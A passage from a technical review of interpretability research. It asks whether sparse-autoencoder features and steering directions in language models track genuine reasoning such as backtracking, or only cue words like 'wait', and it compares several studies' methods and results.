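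However, the selection method probably favoured word features. Using the highest activation in a passage favours a feature that spikes on one word over one that is moderately active throughout. The candidates were also not very good at distinguishing reasoning text from other text. In a check on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 features with the best AUROC averaged only 0.67.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

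Inserting words had no meaningful effect on between 10 and 55% of candidate features in the main combinations. Ma and colleagues sent as many as 20 of these features per combination to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which proposed a pattern that might explain each feature's strongest examples. To test the pattern, Gemini wrote ordinary text that contained it and paraphrased the reasoning to avoid it.

Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. It classified none of the 248 features it analysed as a genuine reasoning feature.

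Feature 4010 of Gemma 3 4B seems to detect the phrase "First, I need to", whatever follows. It was strongly active, at about 677, on a solution that starts with "First", continues "I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses", and adds the 2 marbles she finds to her original 7. It was equally active on a passage Gemini wrote about housework, which begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on to crumbs, paper towels and a messy kitchen. When Gemini rewrote the solution to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", with the same addition and the same answer of 9, the feature was almost inactive.

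Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. For feature 14872, one supposedly non-reasoning passage describes working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which most people would call reasoning. For feature 1123, the original text describes someone considering which areas of AI have advanced recently, while the paraphrase just states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The paraphrase removes the planning, so a feature for planning ought to become inactive.

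It is also unclear how often a valid feature would pass, since Gemini wrote ten new texts per round and even a valid one might fail against that many. Testing an undisputed feature, such as one for a particular city, would show how demanding the procedure is, but Ma and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Features that respond to more than one token

The criteria are strict because they require one feature to track reasoning by itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to both a word and some aspect of the reasoning, or that many features could carry the information together. For example, if several weak signals combine to produce "Wait", as Ward and colleagues propose for backtracking, each signal would fail the criteria even if the combination tracked errors well.

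A sparse autoencoder trained on single-token activations may also be the wrong tool for separating reasoning from its vocabulary. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues instead trained one on activations of the base model Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging preserves directions that persist throughout a chunk and weakens brief ones. In a 128-token chunk, a direction present only on the word "wait" contributes 1/128 of its strength to the average.

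Wang and colleagues removed the cue words from test passages and still detected 66% of the backtracking with these features, compared with less than 5% for two kinds of token-level dictionary. In a random sample, about 35% of the chunk-level features had a consistent meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain, compared with 17% for a standard token-level dictionary. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also reports that features for whole reasoning steps predict a step's correctness at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer.

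This is good evidence that a model's activations encode backtracking separately from the words that usually signal it, even in a base model. But a detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The averages also include the backtracking itself, so they can't show what was active beforehand.

### Why two steering experiments disagree

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of their candidate features, one at a time. Some of the changes in accuracy were large, although their abstract calls them minimal. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 13.6% with the last. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer with the last feature. On 30 AIME problems, one feature made no difference, and the other two lowered the number of correct answers from eight to six and to three.

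*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the study in the previous section. The researchers steered the same model and raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 18.2% to 70.9%, but the two experiments differed in almost every other respect.

| | Ma and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
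| Selection | Largest difference between reasoning and ordinary text | Largest difference at the first generated token, then screening by effect on accuracy |
| Prompt | Step-by-step, with one worked example | Direct answer only |
| Steering position | Apparently every token | First generated token |
| Features and layer | One at a time, layer 22 | Ten together, layer 31 |
| Benchmarks | AIME and GPQA | GSM8K, BBH and GPQA |

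The prompt probably explains much of the disagreement. A feature that makes a model start writing out steps can't help if the model is already doing so. When He and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B while also prompting it to reason step by step, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on GSM8K and fell by 2.2 points on GPQA. So neither group improved this model's reasoning under similar prompts.

The effect of steering also depends on token position. He et al. found that steering Llama-3.1-8B with its single feature worked at the first token, but the effect dropped sharply from the second token onwards and soon almost disappeared. The effect faded more gradually when they steered with ten features. Ma et al. added twice a feature's highest activation, apparently throughout the response. This might have damaged the text even if the feature could have started reasoning.

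The two studies could both be right, because a feature that tracks only vocabulary can still cause reasoning. Steering made "Let" Llama's most likely first token, whereas the most likely ones without steering included "$" and "16". Ma and colleagues point out that a feature can promote a cue word without representing reasoning, and the model may then reason because it has learned to do so after that word. The training experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken" showed that the cue word doesn't need a relevant meaning.

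He and colleagues showed that their feature stays inactive when the model only imitates step-by-step language, but they didn't test it with paraphrases or inserted words. Those tests would show whether their features detect reasoning. To find out whether features that fail the criteria can still trigger reasoning in the model, researchers could steer with Ma and colleagues' candidates at the first token, under a direct-answer prompt.

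### The features before "wait" under the same tests

The promoters that Troitskii and colleagues found would probably fail the test with inserted words. They are most active on "wait" and "But", so putting those words into ordinary text should activate them. They might also respond weakly to a correction that uses neither word.

The promoters could still be relevant to backtracking even if they failed these tests. Troitskii and colleagues chose them for their effect on the next word, before "wait" had appeared, while Ma and colleagues test only what activates a feature. Ma and colleagues' 64-token passages may also contain little backtracking, because they have little room for a mistake and its correction.

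A better test would use ordinary text where "wait" is a likely next word, such as "The bus was late, so we had to". If the promoters are active at "to", they may predict the word in any context. If they are active only after doubtful steps in a calculation, they respond to something about the reasoning.

Another experiment could compare two traces with almost the same vocabulary. One could end "17 times 4 is 64, so the total is 404", and the other "17 times 4 is 68, so the total is 408". If the features were more active after the wrong total across many such pairs, cue words couldn't be the cause. Troitskii and colleagues report neither experiment.

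The suppressors are harder to judge because inserting a few words might not activate them. One is active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and another on final answers to mathematics problems. They could still activate on text that contains no reasoning, such as the last line of a recipe or a page from an answer key.

Ward and colleagues' base-derived direction isn't specific, since activations project positively onto it throughout a trace. It would probably do better on a test with inserted cue words, because it is computed from tokens before "Wait" and doesn't directly promote the word. But those earlier tokens may also contain stock phrases, such as "so the total is". A difference of means keeps whatever the passages share, so the direction could partly represent such a phrase.

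To test whether the direction tracks reasoning or only its vocabulary, one could paraphrase the sentence before a backtrack twice, keeping its mistake in one version and correcting it in the other. If the projection onto the direction depends on the mistake and not on the wording, the direction tracks the content of the reasoning. If it depends on the wording, Ward and colleagues' steering result would still hold, but the direction would be another vocabulary feature that can cause backtracking.

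### Cue words and backtracking can come apart

A model can write more cue words while its reasoning gets worse. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) separately suppressed each of the three features with the highest total activation at layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Suppressing one of them made the model write longer responses with more self-monitoring words, but the text was repetitive and uninformative. Suppressing such a dominant feature may just damage the model's writing, so the result is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

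Some models also backtrack without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal vectors through the same four layers many times before it produces a token. Its training used varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the result of any pass into probabilities for the next token. This let Cui and Ye track the model's preferred answer over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions.

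The study counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three consecutive passes, another later led for at least three, and the model ended on the later one. This happened in 32% of instances. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Plausible wrong options also made the model explore for 54% more passes than obviously unrelated ones did.

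The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of instances with a backtrack, and its accuracy was 34% higher in these than in instances without one. If the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without a backtrack was about 39%. (A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, worse than guessing.) Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but the two groups contain different questions. A fairer test would stop the model just before each switch and compare its answers with and without the switch on the same questions.

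This is also a looser kind of backtracking than returning to an earlier step in a written trace. In ordinary models too, the logit lens finds shallow guesses in the early layers that later layers gradually refine, and some of the switches may be the same process. Still, a model can clearly settle on one answer for several passes and then replace it without any cue word.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, looked for a sign of reasoning that doesn't use a word list. Their measure, StALT, is the average change in a model's activations from one token to the next, with more weight on the layers that do the most to each token. The weighted change at token $t$ is

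$$c_t = \sum_l w_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l} - h_{t-1,l}\big\|, \qquad w_{t,l} \propto e^{\|h_{t,l} - h_{t,l-1}\|},$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, and the weights at each token add up to 1. StALT is the mean of $c_t$ over all generated tokens after the first. The exponential makes the weighting very uneven. If two layers change a token's vector by 10 and 5 units, the layer with the larger change gets over 99% of the weight.

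On mathematics problems, StALT was higher for the trained version of Qwen3-4B in no-think mode than for the base version, and higher still in think mode. Responses in no-think mode were only slightly longer than the base model's, so length can't easily explain the first difference. When Furuya and Tanimura trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems, StALT fell steadily while accuracy improved slightly. They interpret this as a shift from working out answers to relying on memorised patterns.

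StALT also tended to be higher for correct answers in reasoning models. On MATH-500, it separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.70 for response length. For Qwen3-4B, length did slightly better than StALT, at 0.71 compared with 0.69. StALT was much less informative for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with an AUROC of 0.56.

StALT may still depend on vocabulary. The researchers leave out the embedding layer, where each vector depends only on the token, but later layers add to that vector without erasing it. A response with many words that mark abrupt changes, such as "Wait", could therefore have a higher StALT because of its wording alone. Having the base model and the trained model read the same trace would remove the difference in wording. If StALT were still higher in the trained model after adjusting for the overall size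 of each model's activations, the increase would have to come from how the model processes the words.
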